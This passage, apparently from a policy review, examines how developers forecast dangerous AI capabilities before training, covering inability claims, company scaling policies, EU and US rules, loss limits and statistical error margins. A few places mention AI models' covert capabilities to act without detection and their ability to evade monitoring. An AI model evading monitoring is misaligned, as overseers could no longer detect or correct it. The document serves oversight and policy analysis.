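Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false, but suggest that developers could eventually give each one a probability. Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident that the threat list is complete, 90% confident in the proxy tasks, 90% in the allowance for elicitation, and 95% confident that the score will be below the mark. If these are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 69%. A perfect forecast of the score would raise that only to 73%. If one of the claims failed, the model might still be harmless, but the developer would no longer have shown that it is harmless.

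### What the forecast takes for granted

Some of these assumptions are easy to miss. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list three assumptions behind tests of existing models and seven behind forecasts of future ones. They think many of the ten can't currently be justified.

One assumption is that the list of threats is complete. Barnett and Thiergart consider this potentially justifiable for misuse, because the developer only has to find the routes that human attackers could find. They see no way to justify it for an AI acting on its own, which might notice a route that people don't. Even for misuse, they argue that testers have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. Testers normally have an advantage because they can fine-tune the model and remove its safety training. But a thief who steals the weights can do the same, and theft is one of the main reasons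 to review a model before training it.

The template's shortcut of testing only the easiest routes also assumes that what is easy for people is easy for models. Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 give reason to doubt this. The company judged that the model matched top human performers at designing RNA sequences from limited data, yet experts who planned attacks with it found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten. A developer that ranks threats by how hard they are for people could test the wrong ones.

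The proxy tasks also have to be necessary for the harm, so that a model that fails them can't succeed by another route. A test isn't enough just because it resembles the harm or is harder than it. A test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which Anthropic has used on its models, may not meet this requirement. It measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening used by companies that make DNA to order and can then be assembled into a dangerous virus. Anthropic says that the automatic marking may reject some approaches that would work and accept others that wouldn't produce a working virus. A low score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model can't cause the harm, even if the score was forecast accurately. Anthropic plans to stop using the test.

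Many company policies assume that milder precursor skills appear before dangerous ones. For a large training run, the precursor must appear early enough that the previous model would already have shown it. Suppose the dangerous skill needs at least g times as much effective compute as the precursor. If the previous model lacked the precursor, a new model trained with up to g times that model's effective compute should lack the dangerous skill. A run with ten times the compute and a recipe three times as efficient uses 30 times the effective compute, so the previous model's result supports this conclusion only if g is at least 30.

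Nobody knows g for any dangerous skill. Fine-tuning, one of the better-tested ways to get early warning, has given a lead of only two to four times on ordinary benchmarks. Frequent tests during the run would reduce the gap the developer needs, since each test only has to cover the training until the next test. But if the two skills appear together, as Barnett and Thiergart warn they might, g is about 1, and no testing schedule gives much warning.

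### Uninformative tests and general indices

Even a valid test may be too small to support a precise forecast. On the DNA screening test, Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one of ten viruses. If the ten were a random sample of similar problems, this result would be compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. A curve fitted to several results this uncertain could predict almost any success rate.

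Tests are also less informative when models already score near the maximum. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on Anthropic's two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. A slightly better successor and a vastly better one could both score close to the maximum of 1, so the forecaster can't tell them apart. Anthropic has stopped relying on tests of this kind for automated AI research because recent models have passed the highest human scores on many of them.

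Small differences between models' scores can also come from how the test is run. Anthropic recently updated the software it uses to run the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of image-based virology questions from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. With the old version, the score rose from 0.56 for Mythos 5, released in June 2026, to 0.59 for Opus 5, released in July. With the new version, it fell from 0.59 to 0.55. The direction of a trend based on those two models would therefore depend on which version the forecaster used.

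A general index avoids some of these problems by combining many tests, but it is a poor measure of any one dangerous skill. Anthropic found Opus 5, and later Mythos 5.1, comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research. Yet Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in its system card. Anthropic did not specifically train Opus 5 for cyber tasks. A forecast of general ability does not account for such training choices, which can matter more to a reviewer than a few index points.

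The index is imprecise as well. Mythos 5.1 scores 162 on Anthropic's version, with a 95% interval from 158 to 169. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses an internal model that scored only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. Anthropic's staff found it noticeably better in use, and Mowshowitz suspects the index understates the difference.

### Where developers still claim inability

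Goemans and colleagues chose cyberattacks partly because researchers understood the near-term risks fairly well. Two years later, the leading developers can no longer argue that their models are incapable of dangerous cyber tasks. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety policy. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower. GPT-6 Astra then became the first model to reach Critical, according to OpenAI's system card (2026).

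According to OpenAI, a model qualifies as Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. Both are far beyond helping a data analyst perform like an apprentice. Anthropic also relies on safeguards, and says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its cyber and biology safeguards made a general release of Fable 5.2 possible.

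Anthropic has also stopped claiming that its models cannot give significant help with known chemical and biological weapons. It says it is hard to be fully confident either way, but it treats its recent models as able to give such help to people with a basic technical education.

Anthropic still claims inability for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, where the threshold is a model that could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need. In June, Anthropic called this judgement much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. By September, automated tests could no longer support it. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the virology test, on which experts average 0.22, and passed Anthropic's first mark for notable ability at designing RNA sequences. Anthropic describes these sequence tests as necessary but insufficient indicators, so passing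 them doesn't show that the model is dangerous, but Anthropic can no longer use them to show that it is safe.

The claim now rests mainly on experts who tried to plan attacks with the model. None rated it equal to a world-leading expert. They said it produced few new ideas, overly optimistic plans and mistakes that only a specialist would catch. This evidence is relevant, but some of it is weak. In a related exercise on protecting a crop from an engineered disease, teams that included specialists scored only marginally higher than teams of general microbiologists using the same model, and graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups apart. There were only five teams. The experts also mostly used an earlier version of the model, whose weaknesses Anthropic suspects were somewhat more pronounced than the final version's. A reviewer using the template of Goemans and colleagues would count the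 use of an earlier version against the elicitation claim.

Ratings like these are also hard to extrapolate. On a scale from 0 to 4, two chemistry experts gave the model's help a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it a 0. For Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their results without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model is probably still below the threshold, but objects that Anthropic hasn't said what number would put it above. Without that number, even a perfect forecast of the next result couldn't show that the next model will be safe.

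Anthropic's claim that its model could not automate AI research lasted until about November. In September, the company based the claim on findings that the model was not close to replacing its researchers and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Mowshowitz rejected the same conclusion for Mythos 5.2, citing METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current models, so the forecast counted against the inability claim before the measurements did.

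The case that models won't act against their developers still includes a weaker kind of inability claim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the skills to act without detection, and combines this argument with evidence about their behaviour and with monitoring. It lists as a limitation that these capabilities might change suddenly with scale. This matters most for a training run well beyond the frontier.

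### Expert forecasts

A developer can also ask people to predict dangerous abilities directly. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) tested Gemini 1.0 models for persuasion, cyberattacks, the ability to spread and sustain themselves, and the ability to reason about themselves. It found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities. It also reports professional forecasters' predictions of when later models would do well on the tests. OpenAI's Critical rating doesn't show how accurate the cyber predictions were, because OpenAI used different tests and a different threshold.

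For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed biosecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records. Most didn't expect a language model to match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, before the study came out. The experts' median estimate of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the virologists on the test.

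Pimpale and colleagues also predicted that high hacking scores would come later than they did, and Greenblatt underestimated how much Anthropic's progress would speed up. These are only a few cases, and people tend to remember surprising failures. But all of them erred in the dangerous direction by underestimating progress, so a reviewer shouldn't treat expert agreement that a skill is years away as strong evidence that the next model will lack it.

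Experts' forecasts would be more useful if the developer first checked how well the experts predict. Goemans and colleagues mention "prediction evals", which measure how accurately someone can forecast a model's results under untested conditions. A developer could have its experts predict the results of new tests on its current model, then report their errors alongside their forecast for the next model.

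## What do laws, company policies and proposals require before and during a run?

A developer could check its forecasters this way, but almost nothing requires it to. The main laws and company policies apply mostly to models that already exist. None requires a developer to predict a model's score on a test of dangerous skills, with an error range, before training starts.

### Laws in force

The EU AI Act applies earliest in a model's development. Its rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold. Companies plan their computing power in advance, so they often know this before the run begins. Under the Commission's guidelines, they should estimate the number of operations before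 the main pretraining run, with an error of no more than 30%.

This forecast has a stated error margin but covers only compute, which the developer largely controls. The Act also lets a developer argue that a model above the compute threshold is an exception and poses no "systemic risk", its term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. This is close to an inability argument, and the guidelines let the developer support it with forecast benchmark results but set no error margin for those forecasts.

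The EU's Code of Practice sets more detailed duties. It is a voluntary way to comply with the Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it. Each company must divide risks into tiers and estimate when it will have a model in a higher tier than any it has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. No other rule in force requires a forecast so directly. But a company could estimate that it will reach the next tier in 6 to 18 months and start several runs in that time, without saying which of them it expects to reach that tier.

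The Code also requires companies to run lighter tests during development, at points they choose, such as after a certain amount of training compute. They may continue development only if they judge the risk acceptable.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds, test models against them and protect unreleased weights. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. None of these requirements obliges a developer to predict anything about a model before training it.

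### Bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three proposals for federal law: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Congress has passed none of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

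The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so they could still train one without approval. The SAFE AI Act would regulate more of the development process by placing government evaluators inside AI companies and allowing the government to limit how fast capabilities grow.

A limit on growth would give forecasts a legal role, because to comply, a developer would have to predict how capable its next model would be. But most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months. If the best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at the usual 14 points a year, they would gain about 21 points in that time, roughly the difference between GPT-4o and o3 on Anthropic's version of the index.

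### Anthropic's compute rule and its replacement

Three companies once tied their testing to growth in effective compute. OpenAI's first safety policy, from 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's first policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase. In its first policy, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase.

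A rule like this assumes that a model can't go from clearly harmless to dangerous within one interval. On ordinary benchmarks, fine-tuning has given a lead of only two to four times in compute. OpenAI's interval was about as long as the shorter leads, Anthropic's matched the longest, and DeepMind's was longer than any of them. None of the companies had shown that dangerous skills can be predicted further ahead than ordinary ones.

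Under the first version of Anthropic's policy, the company aimed to design tests that would trigger a warning while a model would still need six times its current effective compute to reach the dangerous level. This buffer was larger than the testing interval so that training could continue while staff ran the tests.

From October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a full assessment if effective compute had grown fourfold since the last one, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had built up. Anthropic counted those improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to measure them. During each assessment, staff also had to forecast whether more training and better elicitation would raise the results before the next assessment. The policy described these forecasts as informal and did not require numbers or error ranges.

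*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on LessWrong, objected that the company promised only to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due, and argued for a firm six-month deadline. In the discussion, an Anthropic employee acknowledged that testers had failed to bring out a significant part of a model's ability, but said the risk was low because the model was so far from the thresholds. That defence was reasonable then, but it gets weaker as models approach the thresholds.

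Version 3 of the policy is instead based on a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and regular Risk Reports. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite describes it as a move away from hard commitments and says earlier versions made it easy to think Anthropic had committed to pause under some conditions. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomes the new reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

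Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the Risk Reports and has a section on external review. Anthropic's August report covers models the company had already trained, including unreleased ones, and describes a review before staff start using a model internally. That review happens earlier than one before public release, but still after training.

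### Other company policies

OpenAI's first policy required the company to strengthen its security if it reached, or expected to reach, a "High" level of risk in any category, so a forecast alone could trigger the requirement. The version from April 2025 requires safeguards for High capability before release and for Critical capability even during development. It doesn't require a forecast before training, but a company will struggle to have safeguards ready during development if it waits for test results before preparing them. OpenAI has already rated one model, GPT-6 Astra, Critical for cyberattacks.

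Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy relies on early-warning tests. The company sets an "alert threshold" low enough to catch a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next round of testing. Choosing that threshold means estimating how much the model will improve between rounds, so this policy also relies on a forecast, though it doesn't require the company to publish one. DeepMind can test more often or lower the alert threshold if progress speeds up.

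Companies sometimes act on forecasts, as Anthropic did in November when it declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how quickly this happened. An earlier version of the company's prospectus had warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the announcement, concluded that the model had not met it but called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

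The announcement gave no predicted score or range of dates, so outsiders have nothing to check it against later.

On 30 November, Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its chief executive announced the pause in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also proposes principles for legislation. Pausing release does not prevent theft or misuse inside the company.

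### The Training Authorization Application

*Certified Safe* has the most detailed plan for giving a forecast legal force. It describes a hypothetical US agency, the Federal AI Administration, that would work much as the aviation regulator does when it certifies a new type of aeroplane. A developer would need the agency's permission to start a run of more than 10²⁶ operations. The agency could also choose to review smaller projects with unusual designs.

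To get permission, the developer would file a Training Authorization Application with five parts:

- the model's design, training data and planned uses
- a timeline of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with the exact compute
- predicted capabilities at checkpoints throughout the run
- safety measures for training and testing
- the security of every data centre and other place that would hold the model

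In the third part, the developer would forecast concrete results, such as benchmark scores, and give each a tolerance range reflecting random variation and its own uncertainty. It would have to support the forecasts with data and arguments from scaling laws, earlier models and improvements in its methods. A board of agency officials and independent experts would examine the application and have broad powers to inspect the company and request information. If the board couldn't confirm that the arguments were reasonable, it would probably refuse permission.

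Suppose a developer predicts that a model will score 20 on a hacking test one third of the way through the run, 30 at two thirds and 38 at the end, each within 5 points. If the model scores 29 at the first checkpoint, 4 points above the top of the predicted range, the developer has to revise its later predictions, perhaps to 42 and 52.

If the new forecast is well above the old one, the developer must strengthen its safety and security. The board can stop the run in extreme cases, or if it would probably have refused permission had it seen the new forecast at the start. In this example, the board might stop training if it approved the run because the old forecast of 38 was safely below a threshold of 50.

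The developer could regain the board's confidence by making revised predictions that turn out to be right, or by showing that the unexpected abilities aren't dangerous. It wouldn't have to explain why the model did better than expected, because it may be unable to. The board can check revised predictions only by letting the model train further, so if a surprise occurs near a capability threshold, the board would do better to pause training and test the existing checkpoint thoroughly.

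*Certified Safe* accepts wide tolerance ranges for novel models, as long as the developer narrows them during training. That's fair when uncertainty really is large, but a developer could also choose a wide range just to make sure the result falls inside it. The regulator could remove most of this temptation by basing the required protections on the top of the range instead of the middle, because raising the top would then require stronger protections.

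The regulator also needs a rule for results that fall outside their forecast ranges by chance. If a developer gives 90% ranges for 20 tests at five checkpoints, about ten of the 100 results should fall outside their ranges even if the forecasts are sound, and about five of those should be above them. Automatically pausing after any miss would therefore interrupt almost every run. Several results above their ranges on related tests at the same checkpoint would be more worrying than the same number scattered across the run.

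One of the proposal's examples of an extreme case is a model that matches the best existing models a third of the way through training and is expected to improve much more. This may be normal in a very large run. A model trained with the same recipe as its predecessor but ten times the compute would reach its predecessor's total compute a tenth of the way through. The board should compare the result with the forecast for that checkpoint rather than with the best existing models.

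The proposal concedes that a first version of the system might require approval only before release, with approval before training added later, when theft becomes a bigger concern. It also relies on companies to report their compute honestly, though the author expects spending on this scale to be hard to hide.

### How much checkpoints can catch

Checkpoints are a good way to correct errors in a pretraining forecast. If a new recipe works better than the proxy runs suggested, the loss will be lower than forecast well before the run ends. The developer can then fit its curves to the large model itself and extrapolate over a much shorter range.

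But frontier runs move quickly past anything that anyone has tested. Consider a 90-day run with ten times the predecessor's compute and a recipe three times as efficient, so that it uses 30 times the effective compute in all. If training proceeds at a steady speed, it passes these points:

| Effective compute, compared with the predecessor | Share of the run | Day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 3% | 3 |
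| 4 times | 13% | 12 |
| 6 times | 20% | 18 |
| 16 times | 53% | 48 |
| 30 times | 100% | 90 |

Under Anthropic's original rule, the first test would be due on day 12. If the predecessor's tests had shown only that models were safe up to six times the predecessor's effective compute, the company would have six days to finish testing before the run passed that limit. Fine-tuning a checkpoint and having experts try to misuse it could easily take longer. If the model passed, the next test would be due on day 48, and the company would have until day 72 to complete it. Testers would therefore have the least time at the first checkpoints.

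These dates are somewhat too early. Hoffmann's team found that a checkpoint from the middle of a run has a higher loss than a model whose training schedule was planned to end there, because the learning rate hasn't yet come down. A large model partway through training is thus weaker than a finished model trained with the same compute. But it may improve quickly near the end, when the learning rate falls, and a developer that tests its last checkpoint before then could miss the improvement.

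Testing checkpoints reveals less about gains from post-training. *Certified Safe* counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training, so its predictions and tests would continue through those stages, which is better than stopping after pretraining. It also suggests fine-tuning each checkpoint before testing it, to bring out more of its abilities. But a small amount of fine-tuning wouldn't have revealed what large-scale reinforcement learning added to o3, whose pretraining loss was almost the same as GPT-4o's. The developer would also have to file its predictions before pretraining, when it would have no reinforcement learning results from the new model to extrapolate from.

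If a model is stolen between tests, the next test cannot undo the theft. The developer therefore needs security strong enough for the model it might have by the next test. This still requires a forecast, but a shorter one than before training. If the developer tests at every doubling of effective compute, the forecast only has to cover a twofold increase plus the time the tests take.

### Limiting loss instead

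Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a level of loss, not train beyond it until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models, and then agree on the next limit. This rule doesn't require anyone to forecast capabilities. In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, the suggested milestone is a successor to the systems that currently monitor a model by reading its written reasoning.

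Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity (another name for loss) reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be, and thinks it's possible that nobody is testing for them yet. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a model would have about this loss if it gave the right token a probability of one half each time. Nothing special is known to happen at that point. The prediction extrapolates from the abilities that appeared as loss fell in the past.

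Outsiders have little reason to think anyone could be more specific, which is a serious problem for an inability argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss chart.

A limit on loss avoids the problem because it depends only on the most reliable of the forecast's four links. Before a run, the developer would predict the final loss and show that it stayed above the limit. During the run, it could measure the loss continuously and stop if the loss got too close to the limit. A METR employee, speaking personally in Mowshowitz's post, also thinks loss is a much better basis for limits than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A better training recipe can improve a model without exceeding a cap on compute,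 but the improvement still lowers the loss.

The date when companies would reach the limit is much less certain. Going from 0.80 to 0.70 would take about eight months at the rate OpenAI's loss has fallen since February 2026, but four and a half years at the earlier rate.

Different tokenizers make it harder to apply one loss limit to every company. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two companies have equally good models, each with a total loss of 70 on the same passage. If the first model splits the passage into 100 tokens and the second into 130, their average losses are 0.70 and 0.54. Under a limit of 0.68, the second company would have to stop training while the first could continue.

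A simple correction is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens, which gives both models the same figure. OpenAI staff replied that they hadn't made a specific proposal and that an adjustment wouldn't be hard. Davidmanheim still thinks a company acting in good faith shouldn't leave it to others to explain why its rule would be unfair. Mowshowitz thinks comparing companies matters less at first than seeing how each company's loss changes from one model to the next.

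### Kaplan's objections

凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes three drawbacks that Kaplan sees in basing a limit on loss, though he agrees with the goal of pacing AI development. Above all, he wants to avoid AI improving itself without human oversight.

The first problem is that a limit on loss could block the wrong model, because loss doesn't measure the capabilities a model gains from reinforcement learning. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

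The second drawback is that developers could easily cheat by changing their training so that the measured loss got worse while the model stayed just as capable.

Finally, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which also has safety problems. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and says it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica reports a related worry that companies held back by a limit would use the time to find better ways to train models.

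Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A reviewer can learn more about the danger from these than from loss, but a developer can measure the first two only on a model it has already trained, and can forecast them much less accurately than loss. It would make sense to use loss to decide whether a run may start, and the other measures to decide what the company may do with the trained model.

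### The AI Futures Project's analysis

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, assess a simple version of the idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Under this version, companies would train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They conclude that such a limit would help but that other ways of slowing progress would be better.

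They illustrate the risk of cheating with a model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but its loss on ordinary text would be infinite because it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero. Auditors would notice this trick at once, but subtler versions might be hard to spot. Some cases would be unclear even without any intent to cheat, such as a company that trained its models to predict several tokens at a time. Auditors would need to read the training code, inspect the data and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether its loss fell suspiciously fast.

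Even so, they think a loss limit is harder to game than a company's promise to write a good safety case, because it involves a definite number. This is a fair criticism of safety cases for untrained models, because a developer that chooses its own tests, forecasting method and allowance for post-training has many ways to reach the conclusion it wants.

Larsen and colleagues worry more that company researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit held, without using them in large runs. Someone could steal these methods, or a company that broke the agreement could apply them all at once and make up much of the lost time. A forecast based on the slow period would then be far too low, much as forecasts of OpenAI's loss would have been before February 2026. They would therefore also limit research into better pretraining methods. They note that Pachocki's version would build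 up slightly less unused progress than a cap on all capabilities, because companies could keep improving their models through post-training.

The freedom to do unlimited post-training is also a weakness. They find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's base models into an AI researcher better than any human, which could then help build even more capable systems. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, asks whether OpenAI really means to leave all post-training unlimited.

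### Rules that need no capability forecast

Some proposals avoid forecasts altogether. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests requiring companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. This would leave little for training new models, regardless of how capable they might be. Another option would let companies use a model for AI research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. Auditors could enforce either rule without knowing what the next model will be able to do, though Lifland and colleagues would still measure capabilities to check whether the limits were working.

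Lifland and colleagues' preferred long-term system does depend on safety cases. Independent assessors would estimate the risk from each company, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company that stayed just under that limit all year would run a risk of about 11%. Lifland and colleagues like this approach because it would reward companies for choosing safer methods and let them advance when they had a strong case. They also warn that it would take longer to prepare and would depend on subjective judgements. If a company wanted approval for a model it had not yet trained, the assessors would also have to judge its forecast of the model's capabilities.

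## What error margin should a reviewer demand?

A reviewer has to decide how far below the capability threshold a forecast must fall before the training run may start. The EU's Code of Practice requires a "safety margin" when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* tells companies to allow for improvements after an assessment, for tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, and for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Companies must also report the margins they used, but the Code doesn't give a figure or a way to calculate one.

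A reviewer can calculate a margin from the errors in the developer's past forecasts. The calculation is easy, but with few past forecasts the margin depends heavily on assumptions, and it doesn't account for the chance that the whole method is wrong.

### The range for a line and the range for a new run

A reviewer approves one particular run and so needs a prediction interval, which shows where the result of one new run should fall. A developer that fits a line to its proxy runs can also report a confidence interval, which shows where the line probably lies. The line gives the average result of many runs of the planned size. The prediction interval is wider because a single run also differs from that average, for reasons such as its random seed.

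For a straight line, the typical errors are:

error in the line = s · √(1/n + (x − m)²/S)

error for a new run = s · √(1 + 1/n + (x − m)²/S)

Here n is the number of proxy runs, s is their typical distance from the line, x is the logarithm of the planned run's compute, and m is the average log compute of the proxy runs. S is the sum of the squared differences between each proxy run's log compute and m, so it is larger when the proxy runs cover a wider range of compute.

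Suppose a developer trains proxy runs at five sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, with the largest using 100 times the compute of the smallest. The table gives the typical errors as multiples of s.

| Size of the planned run | Line, 5 proxy runs | New run, 5 proxy runs | Line, 50 proxy runs | New run, 50 proxy runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the data | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.14 | 1.01 |
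| 10 times the largest proxy run | 1.34 | 1.67 | 0.42 | 1.09 |
| 100 times the largest proxy run | 1.95 | 2.19 | 0.62 | 1.17 |

Both errors grow as the developer extends the line further, because a small mistake in the slope then matters more. Extra proxy runs greatly reduce the error in the line, but they reduce the error for the new run much less, because that error can never fall below s. A developer with many small runs could therefore report a narrow confidence interval for the line and still miss the new run's result by several times the interval's width.

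Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, warn that refitting the curve to random resamples of the data, as Hoffmann's team did, measures only how much the fitted curve varies. It leaves out the scatter of new results around the curve and can't show that the formula has the wrong shape.

Test scores scatter too. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) calculated 95% prediction intervals for scores on two public leaderboards, and nearly all of them contained the true score. The width of the intervals varied a lot between benchmarks and came mainly from this scatter, less from estimation error. Training more proxy runs would hardly narrow an interval that is wide mainly because of scatter.

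The formulas above also assume that the developer has chosen the right kind of curve. In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren (2026) draw a similar widening band around a loss forecast, but they take the loss floor and the power law as given. They note that estimating the floor and changing the training recipe both add uncertainty.

### Measuring the error with backtests

A developer can avoid some of these assumptions by checking how far its method has missed before. Bryant and Liu do this in four steps:

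1. Sort the finished runs by compute.
2. Fit the curve to the cheapest 40%, predict the more expensive runs and record every error.
3. Move the cut up by 5% and repeat, stopping when it passes 85%.
4. Find the range that leaves out the most extreme 5% of errors on each side, and put that range around the new forecast.

This gives a 90% prediction interval that can be wider on one side than the other. A safety case needs only the side on which the model turns out stronger than forecast.

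The method works if the new run is similar to the ones in the backtest, which is hard to meet for a frontier run because it goes beyond all of them. Bryant and Liu also pool errors from just above the cut with errors from far above it, so their range doesn't widen with distance. A reviewer should count only errors from forecasts that reached at least as far as the planned run does. In Bryant and Liu's test on the largest models, the new runs used 1.7 to 5.4 times as much compute as any run in the fit. Those errors wouldn't count for a developer planning a tenfold step, who would need backtests over steps at least that large.

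When a developer extrapolates a trend over time, the distance is the number of months ahead. Suppose forecasts three months ahead are typically off by 2 points. Forecasts a year ahead will typically be off by 4 points if the errors in each quarter are independent, or by 8 if the trend has changed slope and every quarter's error is in the same direction.

The reviewer should also check whether the developer's earlier prediction intervals contained the intended share of results. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, intervals meant to contain 80% of test scores contained 74.6% with one version of the method and 77.6% with another. That is fairly good, but the intervals still missed up to about a quarter more often than intended, and the researchers had far more results to learn from than anyone has for frontier models.

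The small number of frontier models is the hardest problem. Suppose a developer has nine past forecast errors and assumes only that the next one comes from the same distribution. The next error is equally likely to take any rank among the ten, so it has a 1 in 10 chance of being the largest. To claim a smaller chance from nine errors, the developer has to make an assumption about the distribution's shape. Without one, getting the chance down to 1 in 1,000 would take 999 past errors.

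### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. The best existing model scores 174 on a capability index, and the developer forecasts 181 for its next model, which is 9 points below the capability threshold of 190. The developer's nine past forecasts, made over similar distances, had errors that averaged zero, with a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 4 points.

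If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4, the model has a 1.2% chance of crossing the threshold. But nobody knows the true standard deviation. The nine errors might have been unusually small by luck, and the true figure could be 5 or 6, which would make a 9-point error much more likely.

The usual correction is to replace the bell curve with a t-distribution, which allows for every plausible value of the true standard deviation. It has fatter tails, meaning that it gives large errors a higher probability, and the tails get fatter as the number of past forecasts falls. Nine forecasts give a t-distribution with 8 degrees of freedom, and the chance of crossing rises to 2.7%. (It would be 3.3% with a further allowance for uncertainty in the average error.)

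The correction matters more as the reviewer gets stricter. This table shows how many points below the threshold the forecast must be, still assuming a standard deviation of 4.

| Past forecasts | 5% chance of crossing | 1% chance | 1 in 1,000 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.5 | 15.0 | 28.7 |
| 9 | 7.4 | 11.6 | 18.0 |
| 30 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 13.6 |
| Unlimited (bell curve) | 6.6 | 9.3 | 12.4 |

For a 1 in 1,000 chance with nine past forecasts, the developer's forecast can be no higher than 172. That is below the existing frontier, so a reviewer applying this rule would refuse even a run that the developer expected to match its current model.

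The size of the step partly explains this absurd-sounding result. The 4-point errors come from forecasts of fairly large advances, and a developer that took smaller steps would probably make smaller errors. If its errors had a standard deviation of 3, it could meet the same requirement with a forecast of up to 176.5.

The 2.7% could be too low for other reasons. If past forecasts were on average 2 points below the true score, the developer should correct its forecast to 183, and the chance of crossing rises to 5.9%. Past forecasts may also not be independent, because several may concern the same model or the same burst of progress, as some of the index forecasts examined earlier did. If the nine forecasts carry only as much information as five independent ones, the original 2.7% becomes 4.4%.

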